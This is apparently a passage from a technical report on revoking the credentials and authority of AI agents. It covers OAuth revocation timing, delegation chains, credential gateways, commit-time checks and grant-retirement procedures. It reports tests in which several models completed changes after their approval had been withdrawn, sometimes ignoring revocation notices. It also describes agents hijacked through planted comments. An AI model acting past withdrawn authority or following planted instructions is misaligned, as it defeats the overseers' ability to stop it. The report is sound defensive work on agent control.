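| Stopping the process | The program on that machine | All its credentials, and sub-agents on other machines |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* warns against relying on any single stop signal. For example, after a program exits, credentials it has passed to other machines may still carry its authority.

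Deleting the account is the most thorough of the four, but only if other systems are notified. South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything attached to it. If a company only revokes a compromised agent's access, other services may keep its registration and still trust it. To remove the agent completely, the central login system deletes its record and instructs every connected service to remove it from access lists. Somebody must also take over or remove whatever the agent owned, such as stored files.

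The order of these steps can matter. Suppose the developer notices at minute 10 that the agent is acting on a planted comment. If she invalidates its access token first, its software can use the refresh token to get another. If she stops the process first, the system that manages it may restart it with the same credentials. She should withdraw the grant first, so the issuer supplies no replacements, and then invalidate the live tokens and stop the process. If the team's gateway has a stop switch, she can use it before anything else to block requests while she does this.

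### What an OAuth revocation request does

OAuth has a standard request for cancelling a token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires issuers that offer this request to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When software revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can also revoke access tokens should cancel those from the same grant. If the software revokes only an access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the build agent could use it to get a new push token seconds later.

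The revocation request has to come from the software that received the token, and the issuer refuses it from any other client. This works well for software that revokes its token when the user logs out or uninstalls the app. A hijacked agent's software may never send the request, so the developer has to withdraw the grant at the issuer. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for this but leave the method to the issuer.

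A reply of "success" can also mislead, because the issuer sends the same code whether it has cancelled a live token or received a string that was never valid. A faulty clean-up script that dropped the last character of every token would cancel nothing but report success each time. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the software must treat the token as still existing.

### How a revocation reaches the service

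Cancelling a token in the issuer's records has no effect on a service that never consults them. Suppose the team gives the agent a 60-minute push token at the start of the build, and the developer revokes it at minute 10. If the code-hosting service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the token stays usable for up to

60 − 10 = 50 minutes.

The service can instead check each token it receives with the issuer. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the service sends the token and the issuer replies whether it is active, often adding its permissions and expiry time. The service may store and reuse the reply to reduce traffic. If it stores replies for 60 seconds, a revoked token works for at most one more minute, ignoring message delays.

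Other methods avoid a lookup for each request. An issuer can publish a list of the identifiers of revoked tokens, which each service can download every few minutes. It can also issue only short-lived tokens and refuse to renew them after a revocation, as Subramanian and Sengupta suggest with tokens that last about five minutes. Or it can push a message to each service as soon as somebody revokes a grant.

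| Method | Longest use after the revocation | If the issuer becomes unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry check only | 50 minutes | Tokens work until they expire |
| Lookup on every use | Almost none | The service must refuse requests or accept them unchecked |
| Lookup with a 60-second cache | 1 minute | The service faces the same choice within a minute |
| List downloaded every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | The service works from an old list |
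| Five-minute tokens without renewal | 5 minutes | Every agent loses access within five minutes |
| Pushed message | Seconds, or 50 minutes if the message gets lost | No new revocations arrive |

Caching and offline checks lengthen the delay during which a fast agent can keep acting. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a design for revoking delegations between agents, suggest allowing for

v × (TTL + δ)

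operations after a revocation. Here v is again the agent's rate of work, TTL is how long a service may rely on the information it already has, and δ is how long the revocation takes to travel. At 20 calls a second, with a 60-second cache and five seconds of travel, an agent could make 1,300 more calls. With 50 minutes of offline checking, it could make 60,000. The build agent averages 1.6 calls a minute, so it would make about 80 calls in 50 minutes and one or two in 65 seconds.

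### The price of a faster check

If each lookup takes 50 milliseconds, a lookup on every use adds only two seconds to the build agent's 25-minute run of 40 calls. The same lookup would halve the speed of an agent that makes 20 calls a second, one after another, because each of those calls takes only 50 milliseconds. With a 60-second cache, the service would send one lookup a minute for that agent instead of hundreds.

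Lookups also make the service depend on the issuer. Suppose each is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently. If the service refuses requests whenever it can't reach the issuer, agents can use it only when both are working, which is

0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8 percent

of the time. The expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to 17.5. The service could avoid this by accepting unchecked tokens during an outage, but then an attacker who can block the lookups can keep using a revoked token.

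The team can choose a different rule for each permission. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn caching off, though this increases traffic. The build team might do this for deployments to the live service, allow a 60-second cache for pushes, and let agents continue reading code if the issuer fails. Under any of these rules, a service must not use a stored reply after the token expires.

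The service needs its own credential to look up tokens with the issuer. Otherwise, an attacker could send the issuer guessed tokens until it found a valid one. Each service's lookup credential is another secret that the organisation has to protect and eventually replace.

### Pushed security events

Companies often let employees log in to outside services through the company's own login system. Until recently, that system had no standard way to notify a service of a security problem after an employee had logged in, even though sessions could last for weeks. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, addressed this with the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for sending security events between systems. It announced the final version in September 2025, together with two standards that define the events (OpenID Foundation, 2025). The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP)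 covers changes to a login session, and the other standard covers changes to an account's security. Apple, IBM and Okta were among the early adopters.

An event identifies who is affected and what has changed. One example in the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) reports that a session has ended for a particular user, device and organisation because the device no longer complies with company policy. Another type of event reports that information inside a token has changed, which could prompt a service to reconsider a permission without ending the whole session.

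Companies also need to agree on which features their products will support. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets a minimum, but it remains a draft. The foundation opened a public review in July 2026, and in September the working group decided to revise the text and restart the process, according to the foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The new reviews take 75 days and the vote another 14, so the profile can't become final before mid-December 2026.

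CAEP's examples concern people's sessions and devices. To end one agent's push access, the issuer would have to name that agent in the event, and the code-hosting service would have to know which tokens belong to it. If the agent uses a developer's login, an event about the agent could also end the developer's session.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) is a draft standard that would let a security tool tell an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens and make her log in again. This is useful when a thief has taken over her account. But when only one of her agents has misbehaved, it also interrupts her and every other agent that works under her name, which is another reason to give each agent its own account.

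A pushed event helps only if it arrives and the receiving service acts on it. The team should therefore also keep a short expiry time or a cached lookup, so that a lost event delays revocation by minutes instead of leaving the token usable for the rest of its life.

### Tokens that agents make for other agents

Revocation is harder when agents can make narrower tokens for sub-agents without contacting the issuer, as the Macaroon and Biscuit token formats allow. South describes cancelling these tokens as a largely unsolved problem.

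Subramanian and Sengupta propose that every token refer to the one it came from. In their example, a user gives an agent called Atlas $5,000 to arrange a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. Atlas gives a second agent, Skyway, permission to reserve flights for up to $1,500. If the user revokes Atlas's token, Skyway's token still looks valid. But the airline's system follows the reference back to Atlas's token, finds that the user has revoked it, and refuses the reservation.

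This lets anyone in the chain cut off everything below them, but each link adds to the delay. If a lookup takes 50 milliseconds and the chain has four tokens, checking them one after another takes 200 milliseconds. The chain may also cross several companies, and the airline can't finish the check if any of those companies' systems is down.

A cryptographic accumulator, a compact summary of all currently valid tokens, could avoid the walk along the chain. Each token carries a proof that the summary includes it. When an issuer revokes a token, it publishes a new summary, and the old proof no longer works. Subramanian and Sengupta warn that the cryptography is complex to manage, and services still need to obtain the latest summary.

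The simplest alternative is to prohibit offline copies. Each agent then asks the issuer for a narrower token for its sub-agent, so the issuer has a record of every token it must cancel. South notes that this makes revocation easier but adds delay whenever an agent delegates. For the build team, whose agents all work inside one company, a delay of a fraction of a second is a minor drawback. This approach would be harder to arrange for agents from many companies with no common issuer.

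### Deciding who loses access

When an agent loses its permission, the issuer also has to decide whether the agents recruited by that agent keep theirs. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, give two cases involving employees. If an employee moves to another job in the company, the people she authorized should probably keep their access, but if she has abused her rights, they should probably lose it.

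They use a classification that Hagström and colleagues published in 2001, which breaks a revocation down into three choices.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the recipient authorized | Local: they keep their access | Global: they lose access that depended on the recipient |
| The recipient's permissions from other people | Weak: they remain | Strong: the revoker also removes those that depend on her own authority |
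| The record of the grant | Delete: the system removes it | Negative: the system blocks it until someone lifts the block |

These three two-way choices combine into eight kinds of revocation. If the developer replaces the build agent with a newer version, a local revocation lets the old agent's test-running sub-agent continue, with the developer now recorded as the source of the sub-agent's permission. If a planted instruction has misled the build agent, she needs a global revocation, because the sub-agent may have received the same instruction. A negative revocation is useful while she investigates, because she can restore everything if the alarm was false.

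A global revocation can still remove too much access when two agents share a sub-agent. Suppose the build agent and a release agent have both authorized the same test agent, which has authorized a reporting agent. If the developer withdraws the build agent's delegation to the test agent, a rule that cuts off everything downstream would also stop the tests and reports for the release agent, whose permission nobody has withdrawn.

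Liu and colleagues define exactly who should lose access. They draw the agents as points in a graph G, with an arrow for each delegation. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that have at least one unbroken path from a trusted starting point, such as the developer. If she withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose access are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

In the example this set is empty, because the test agent and the reporting agent still have a path through the release agent.

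The opposite mistake is to cut off too few agents. If the reporting agent belongs to another company and its only permission comes through the build agent, it should lose access when the developer withdraws that delegation. A system that searches only its own company's records will miss the reporting agent.

Liu and colleagues tested these rules on workflows in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation.

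| Rule | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off everything downstream | 35.7% | Stops shared agents that have another valid path |
| Search one organisation's records | 49.0% | Misses agents in other organisations |
| Remove agents with no remaining path | 100% | None, by definition |

In 320 of the withdrawals, the agent had another valid path, and the downstream rule cut it off every time. The search of one organisation's records failed in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary. The third rule scores 100 percent because the other two are measured against it, so the useful finding is how often they differ from it. The percentages reflect workflows that Liu and colleagues chose, and the repeated runs add little evidence. But sharing also seems common in practice. Of 47 workflow graphs they extracted from other people's LangGraph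 applications, 31 had a component with more than one incoming connection.

When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the issuer can miss agents that should lose access. Suppose the developer withdraws both delegations to the test agent. If the issuer checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds each time that the other path remains, so it cuts off no agents. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases. The issuer can avoid the error by removing all the withdrawn delegations before it looks for remaining paths.

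Liu and colleagues assume that one valid path is enough. A company that requires two approvals for an agent would need a different rule. If an attacker controls the test agent itself, the company should cut it off completely, however many valid paths lead to it.

Even an uncompromised agent with another valid path shouldn't necessarily finish all its work. If the test agent continues a job it received from the build agent, the withdrawn permission still has an effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes recording which grant supports each job. After the revocation, the agent can continue a job only if the system switches it to another grant that is sufficient by itself. The release agent's tests could then proceed, but tests for the cancelled build would stop unless the release agent's grant also covered them.

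The same design reports one of three results: the old authority is gone, some of it is still live, or its status is unknown. A service that doesn't respond counts as unknown, however long the system has waited. This is more cautious than a revocation button that shows success as soon as the issuer receives the request. But the result covers only the credentials and services on the system's list, and organisations often have credentials that aren't on any list.

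### Credentials that nobody revoked

Lodderstedt and colleagues describe how an ordinary app can leave a credential behind. When a user uninstalls the app, the issuer still has a valid authorization for it, and the user may not know that. Agents can leave many more credentials behind, since one task may start several sub-agents that connect to different tools and then shut down without cancelling their authorizations.

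Copies of a credential can also spread beyond the software that received it. In the build example, the agent might print all its environment settings to debug a failing test. If the settings include a database password, the password enters the model's context and the saved session transcript. The agent may also copy it into a notes file for later runs, and the test system may save the output in a log. Deleting the agent's account removes none of these copies, and the password still works for anyone who finds one.

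Revocation can't remove information the agent has already obtained. Zhou and Zhang point out that ending access to a data source blocks future reads, but stored copies need separate controls. If the information is a working password, reading it once can give the agent lasting access to another system.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets and so has a commercial interest in the problem, reported in 2025 that people had added about 23.8 million new secrets to public GitHub repositories during 2024. It also retested secrets it had detected in 2022 and found that 70 percent of those valid then still worked. The figures don't show how much access each secret gave, but they suggest that owners often fail to revoke a credential even when anyone on the internet can read it. Deleting a secret from the current version of a file still leaves it in the repository's history.

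### The Salesloft Drift thefts

An attack in August 2025 shows how one set of leftover credentials can expose another. Salesloft's Drift, a chat tool for company websites, used OAuth tokens to connect to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests.

According to Salesloft's account of the investigation, an attacker had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker later entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. Google's threat researchers found that the attacker used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August.

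That revocation ended the attacker's access through Drift, but the exported data contained more credentials. Google's researchers reported that the attacker searched the data for cloud access keys, passwords and other tokens. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. It saw no sign of misuse but replaced them all. It also told customers to replace any credentials they had sent to its support team, since people often paste logs and keys into support requests.

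Two companies could cancel the Drift tokens together because they all belonged to one app. The secrets in the support requests came from many issuers, so each owner had to find and replace its own. A shorter lifetime for Drift's access tokens would have done little if the attacker also had the refresh tokens, but shorter lifetimes would have made any access tokens in old support requests useless once they expired.

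### Finding and replacing credentials

To revoke a credential quickly, an organisation needs to know that it exists. An inventory can record which agent uses each credential, which services accept it, who is responsible for it and how to cancel it. The issuer can supply much of this information for the tokens it has issued. It can't list keys that employees created directly in outside services or pasted into files, so the organisation also has to search its code, logs and agent transcripts. The inventory should contain identifiers instead of the secrets, so that someone who breaks into it can't steal them.

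Each agent also needs a named owner who can say whether it is still in use. South describes experimental work that extends SCIM, a standard for managing employee accounts across many services, to agents. Each agent would have a record listing its owners and group memberships, and deleting the record would start the agent's removal from connected services. When an owner leaves the company, somebody else has to take over the agent or shut it down. Otherwise, security staff may find an unfamiliar key and leave it active for fear of breaking something.

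Rotation, which MCP requires for some refresh tokens, also limits how long a copied key works, even if nobody notices the theft. If a team rotates a key every 90 days and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any time, the copy works for 45 days on average and 90 at most. With daily rotation, the average falls to 12 hours.

The team has to give the new key to every program that needs it before cancelling the old one, and any program missing from the inventory will stop working. The team can reduce this risk by disabling the old key for a day before deleting it, so that they can switch it back on if something important fails. A team that suspects theft should disable the old key immediately and accept some failures, because a thief can keep using it even after the team creates a new one.

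### Keeping secrets away from the agent

If a gateway holds the credential, as in a brokered session, the agent can't leave a copy in its memory. South notes that a gateway can also connect agents to older services that accept only a permanent key. The agent presents a short-lived token that identifies it, and the gateway checks the request, then exchanges the token for the key.

Revocation is simpler when a gateway holds the keys instead of the agents. If 30 agents each have a copy of the keys for five services, there are 150 copies to find and replace. With a gateway, there are five. To cut off one agent, the developer tells the gateway to refuse its requests, and the other 29 can continue working without a change of keys.

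Subramanian and Sengupta propose a wallet, a separate program that stores a user's keys and signs proofs for services. An agent can ask the wallet to prove, for example, that the user has enough money for a flight, but it can't read the keys. All refusals look the same, so that an attacker who controls the agent can't learn the wallet's rules by trying different requests. The proof could still leak if it enters the model's context, so the wallet can send it directly to the airline and tell the agent only whether it passed.

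Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that keep credentials away from agents in similar ways. MiniScope relays an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent reusable credentials, and cancels session tokens when the user revokes the authorization behind them. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. A custodian program holds the credential, checks that the request matches the approval, and carries out the operation itself.

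A gateway that compares each request with the current grant, much as SUDP's custodian compares it with the approval, can refuse a harmful push that an identity check alone would allow. The gateway should also remove secrets from replies, because some services return new keys, which would otherwise enter the agent's context.

A gateway also can't protect a service that the agent can reach by another route. If the team moves the push token to the gateway but leaves a copy in the agent's configuration file, the agent can still push directly, and so can anyone who reads the file. The team should replace every credential when it moves to a gateway, so that the copies in files, logs and transcripts stop working.

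## Actions that take effect after permission has ended

Once a developer has revoked an agent's access and replaced every credential, the agent can make no new requests, but a service may still carry out one it accepted earlier. Suppose the build agent asks the deployment service at minute 22 to put the fix on staging. The service checks the agent's permission, finds it valid and adds the job to a queue. At minute 23, the developer spots a mistake in the fix and revokes the permission. At minute 24, the job reaches the front of the queue and the service puts the faulty version on staging, even though the check and the revocation both worked correctly.

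The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still prevent an action's lasting effect, such as when the service switches staging to the new version in the deployment, or when a mail server hands over an email for delivery. A revocation that arrives before the commit point can prevent the effect only if the service rechecks the permission. Sending the revocation notice faster would not have helped the developer, because the service never rechecked permission for a job already in its queue.

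### One complete justification

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, under which a service may apply an effect only if at least one complete and current justification covers that exact effect at the commit point. A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | What the service checks | In the build example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live grant covers this action | The permission to deploy is still in force |
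| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The branch still contains the code that passed the tests |
| Dependencies | Everything that had to come first is finished | The test run is complete |
| Binding | The request matches what the grant names | The version and the server are the approved ones |
| Eligibility | This line of work may still act | The developer hasn't cancelled the run |

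The service has to make these checks and apply the effect in one indivisible step, because otherwise a revocation can arrive between the check and the write.

The parts must also belong together. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent needs approval to change a support ticket. A reviewer gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The reviewer gives approval 4 for version 8 but later revokes it.

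| | Version the reviewer saw | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No |

Suppose the service checks for an approval in force and finds approval 3. It then checks for evidence that a reviewer saw the current version and finds approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, so the service allows the change, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

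In symbols, the faulty service asks whether

(∃ J: the grant in J is live) ∧ (∃ K: the premises in K are current),

where J and K can be different approvals. The correct test uses the same approval for both:

∃ J: the grant in J is live ∧ the premises in J are current.

Santos-Grueiro enforces this by requiring every piece of evidence to carry the identifier of its justification. The service then rejects any combination of evidence from different justifications. If approval 4 were still live, the service could apply the change under that approval alone, even though approval 3 is out of date.

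A computer-checked proof shows that every effect the service applies under this rule has a complete justification. The proof assumes that every protected effect passes through the service, that the check and the write happen as a single indivisible step, and that the policy lists every relevant fact. If the team forgets to list the test result as a premise, the service can deploy untested code without breaking the rule.

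### Approvals that didn't cover the action

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories, from three agent products, in which a product did something that its approval didn't cover. The vendors have fixed all of them. In 12 cases, nothing had changed since the approval, but it had never covered what the product did, for instance because the product showed the user only part of a command. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a company policy became stricter.

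In the 12 cases, the approval was valid but belonged to a different action, so faster revocation would not have helped. The service would have had to compare the full request with the approval. The 17 advisories show that these failures occur in released software, but 13 of them concern one product, so they provide little evidence of how common the failures are. Santos-Grueiro found mixed approvals like the one in the ticket example only in tests built to produce them, and found no real case.

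### Do agents notice that permission has gone?

An agent could itself check that its approval still holds. Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would do this on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

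In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a notice of the change, or had a tool throughout for looking up the current status. Each model had 36 runs of each kind. The services did not check the approval themselves.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
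| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task without authority. The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's cybersecurity filter blocked some requests.

Some of the failures without a signal were unavoidable, because nothing the agent could read showed the change. But in 14 of each model's runs, the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the records, and the four models with full results still made between 8 and 13 unauthorized changes each.

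Notices worked well for the three strongest models but less well for Qwen, mainly because Qwen often sent the final change together with the preparatory request, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

The tasks were artificial, and each model tried each version once, so the exact rates may not carry over to real work. But even an agent that always responds to notices can't respond to one that comes after its last decision. LangChain, a framework for building agents, pauses a run while a person considers a proposed change, then carries it out without checking whether the facts are still the same. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, it applied all 28 changes whose authority had disappeared during the pause, and the model had no turn in which to react.

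A team that measures only whether agents finish their tasks won't notice actions that take effect after permission has ended. On three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, Santos-Grueiro revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. Every model except Qwen still made the change in every run. The benchmark gave full marks each time because it scores only the final state of the database.

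### Checking the grant at the write

A service that checks the grant before acting doesn't rely on the agent to notice that permission has ended. To test this, Santos-Grueiro had agents fix two old bugs in a real software library, run the tests and publish the result. The agents ran on OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. In some runs, the owner revoked permission to publish after the agent had read the approval, without telling the agent.

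GPT, Fable and Sonnet had a total of 12 runs in which the grant was revoked and the service checked only whether the target had changed. The service published all 12 fixes, and all of them passed their tests. In 12 more runs with a revoked grant, the service also checked the grant in the same step as the publication, and it published none of the fixes. With this added check, it still accepted all 12 publications in runs where the grant had not been revoked. Qwen and Gemma seldom got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about the effect of checking the grant.

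The difference between 12 and none was certain in advance because only one service checked the grant. The agents' behavior after a refusal was less predictable. In 11 of the 12 runs, the agent followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a staging area for which it had a separate grant. In the remaining run, it stopped. A refusal at the commit point therefore doesn't have to waste the whole run if the team gives the agent a permitted alternative.

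Checking the approval just before the write is not enough. In another test, the agent's software reread the approval and then sent its change to a ticket service. This stopped every change whose approval had ended before the reread, but none of those whose approval ended after it.

The combined check adds little delay. Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same rules. This figure covers only the extra delay from making the checker work for many services, so a service that now checks nothing would slow down by more.

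Unnecessary refusals are a more serious problem. If an approval depends on the version number of a whole ticket, any edit to the ticket cancels it, even an edit to an unrelated field. An agent can also cancel its own approval. When the models sent two approved changes to the same ticket together, the first change gave the ticket a new version number, so the service refused the second. Teams can avoid some of these refusals by making each approval depend only on the facts that matter to the change. In nine harmless cases, checks on relevant facts allowed all nine changes, while checks on a counter for the whole service allowed none.

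### One-use reservations between services

The permission check and the write can happen in one step only if the same service controls both. Often one service records approvals and another holds the data. A ticket service, for example, can check the approval service's records to see whether an approval is still valid, but the approval may end before the ticket service writes the data.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a one-use reservation:

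1. The approval service checks that the justification is complete and current.
2. It issues a signed reservation that names the exact change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a number that it never uses again.
3. The agent's software sends the reservation to the ticket service with the change.
4. In one step, the ticket service checks the reservation, records its number as used and applies the change.

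The ticket service no longer needs to contact the approval service, so a revocation after step 2 doesn't reach it. In one test using a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was set to expire at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The ticket service would still accept the reservation through tick 12, but refused it at tick 13. It also refused a second use of the reservation.

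The reservation is a very short lease, and its length limits how long authority can survive revocation. If a reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the change can happen at most

τ + 2ε

after issue. With a 300-millisecond reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 302 milliseconds. A team that can't accept even this delay needs reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a method that makes both services commit together.

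A reservation that is too short expires before the agent's software can use it. Santos-Grueiro measured this on cloud machines with 16 programs working at once.

| Reservation lasts | Completed, each program changing a different record | Completed, all changing the same record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 95.5–96.75% | 6.25% |
| 300 milliseconds | 99.95–100% | Not tested |
| 1 second | 100% | 6.25% |
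| 10 seconds | Not tested | 6.25% |

A 300-millisecond reservation was almost always long enough when the programs changed different records. When all 16 changed the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the first change had moved the record to a new version. A longer reservation can't prevent those failures, and it extends the time in which a revoked approval can still cause harm.

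The right length for a reservation also depends on the software that sends the requests. On a desktop computer, with all 16 workers inside one program, the typical wait between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost nothing finished within 100 milliseconds. Running each worker as a separate program cut the wait to about 21 milliseconds. A team should therefore measure its own delays before choosing a limit. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's life only on the simulated clock, not between real services under load.

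### Work that the agent has already sent off

Reservations suit a change that happens within a second. An agent can also start a job that keeps running for hours on its own, and revoking the agent's token may not stop that job.

| What the agent leaves behind | Example | Why it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | A deployment waiting its turn | The service checked the permission when the job joined the queue |
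| Timer | A script that deletes old branches at midnight | The scheduler starts it under its own account |
| Webhook, a request that one service automatically sends another after an event | A new branch that triggers a build elsewhere | The code-hosting service sends the request, not the agent |
| Remote task | A security review by another company's agent | The other company's agent has its own credentials |

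In a second paper, *When Does Authorization End?* (2026), Santos-Grueiro looked for late effects in widely deployed systems. One test used Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines. Santos-Grueiro paused a request just after the permission check, then removed the only role that allowed it. Kubernetes refused a new request of the same kind, which suggested that the revocation had worked. But when the paused request resumed, Kubernetes stored its result in all 30 trials.

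The counters in NATS, a system for passing messages between programs, were more misleading. After an operator deleted a set of messages, they showed none stored and none waiting, but a program that had already received one of the messages still acted on it in all 30 trials. The counters were accurate but covered only messages still inside NATS.

In all 10 trials, Kafka, which records streams of events on a group of servers, accepted a forbidden write after reporting that the permission had been removed. Even after every server had applied the removal, a request that had passed its permission check earlier could still write its data.

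These tests held requests back on purpose, so they show that late effects can happen but don't measure how often. Santos-Grueiro tested three repairs, each for a different cause.

**A request can be tied to what the person approved.** GitHub's programming interface lets a caller require that a proposed change be merged only if the code is still the version the reviewer saw. In 25 pairs of trials, this condition blocked every merge of altered code and allowed every merge of unaltered code. The GitHub tool that agents use through the Model Context Protocol didn't offer the condition, and in a controlled run it merged a version that nobody had reviewed. Such gaps may be common in agent tools. Of 20 operations in several systems, the agent tool kept the relevant safety control intact in 11, and omitted, weakened or moved it in the other nine.

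In Kubernetes, checking permission again after the pause reduced the number of actions that took effect after permission had ended from 30 to zero, without blocking any authorized requests. Permission can still end in the short gap between this check and the write to storage, because Kubernetes does them in separate steps.

Santos-Grueiro built a gate for Kafka that refuses new requests under a revoked permission and reports that the revocation succeeded only when all earlier requests under that permission have finished. The gate let unrelated requests continue, but reduced writes per second by 15 to 19 percent in the test system.

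Undoing a late effect doesn't count as a repair under this definition. If the rule is that customer data must never become public, an agent that posts it and deletes it a minute later has still broken the rule.

### Why three stop signals can still be wrong

An engineer who wants to stop an agent completely may cancel its task, revoke its token and wait for its program to exit. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang show that even when all three steps succeed, an action the agent started earlier can still take effect.

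In one example, an agent reserves something at an outside provider and puts a message in a queue that tells a remote worker to complete the reservation. An engineer cancels the task, receives a confirmation and revokes the token, and the program exits. The queue had already accepted the message, so the remote worker still reads it and completes the reservation.

Each signal was true but covered less than she needed. A confirmed cancellation means only that a service has accepted the request to cancel, and both the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, treat cancellation as an attempt. The program's exit didn't stop the remote worker. Revoking the token doesn't affect the reservation if the provider checked the token only when the agent made the reservation.

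The same problem can arise within a single piece of software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that, in common agent frameworks, a run could still produce effects after a user cancelled it or its time limit passed.

### Shutting down everything a grant started

Zhu and Wang propose a five-step procedure that ends one root grant, the original authorization from which an agent's other permissions come, and then determines whether anything can still happen under it. The build agent's root grant is the one the issuer created when the developer approved the plan.

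1. **Retire the grant.** The issuer permanently marks the root grant as retired. From then on, nobody can create or widen a permission that depends on it. In the same step, the issuer fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit.
2. **Find the work that depends on it.** Jobs that the system can switch to another sufficient grant may continue, as described earlier, but the switch can't widen what they may do.
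3. **Block it at every receiving service.** Each service writes a barrier into its own log. It refuses any effect under the retired grant that comes up for commitment after the barrier.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has a unique identifier and must reach a known end: a listed job accepted it, a barrier stopped it, or it expired.
5. **Give an answer.** A separate program examines the evidence and answers yes, no or unknown.

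If the grant were retired without the barriers, the queued deployment could still run. With the barrier in place, the deployment service checks the grant again at minute 24, when the job is about to commit, and stops it. Each service must confirm that it has applied its own barrier, since delivery of a notice is weak evidence that the service has acted on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) found in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that 112 of 225 calls still took effect because some gateways hadn't applied a revocation that a server had received and stored for them.

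Each service only has to check whether an effect comes before or after the barrier in its own log, so the services' clocks don't need to agree on the exact time of the revocation.

Messages need separate treatment because two services can both report that they have nothing left to do while a message is travelling between them. One reports an empty outbox just before it sends the message, and the other reports an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Let T be the list of messages that the issuer fixed in step 1. The procedure requires

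messages sent = T = messages with a known end.

Zhu and Wang compare individual identifiers instead of totals, so that a lost message and a duplicate can't cancel each other out.

The answer is "yes" only if every service on the list has a barrier, every dependent job has ended or moved to another grant, and every message has a known end. It is "no" if there is evidence that something is still live, even if other evidence is missing. Otherwise it is "unknown".

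The procedure can return "yes" even if a deployment took effect after the developer pressed stop. Suppose the issuer retires the grant at 10:00:00 and the deployment service installs its barrier at 10:00:05. A deployment that commits at 10:00:02 remains in effect, but the service has to produce a signed record of it so the developer knows she has something to repair.

### Tests and limits of the procedure

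Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, they gave a worker program the same scheduled effect each time and tried different ways of stopping it.

| What the controller did | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The effect happened in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the grant | 1 | The effect happened |
| Did both and installed a barrier | 2 | The service refused the effect in both |

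The barrier also held after a restart, and against a program that had loaded its records before the revocation. In two cases with missing evidence, the procedure correctly returned "unknown". All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified, and a separately written checker confirmed every result. Zhu and Wang then made 44 false versions of the records and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the files looked intact, but the checker rejected all of them.

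The effects in these tests were harmless entries in a local file, and no outside provider took part. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and the expected results. The perfect scores therefore show that the program follows its own rules, but not whether real queues, schedulers and cloud services can supply the evidence it needs.

The procedure covers only listed services, so it could answer "yes" while an unlisted webhook was still active. A listed service produces "unknown" for as long as it can't report its pending work, install a barrier or guarantee an expiry time. No program could do better, because such a service looks the same from the outside whether or not an effect is on its way. A team that relies on many such services would get "unknown" most of the time, though the engineer would at least know which services to investigate.

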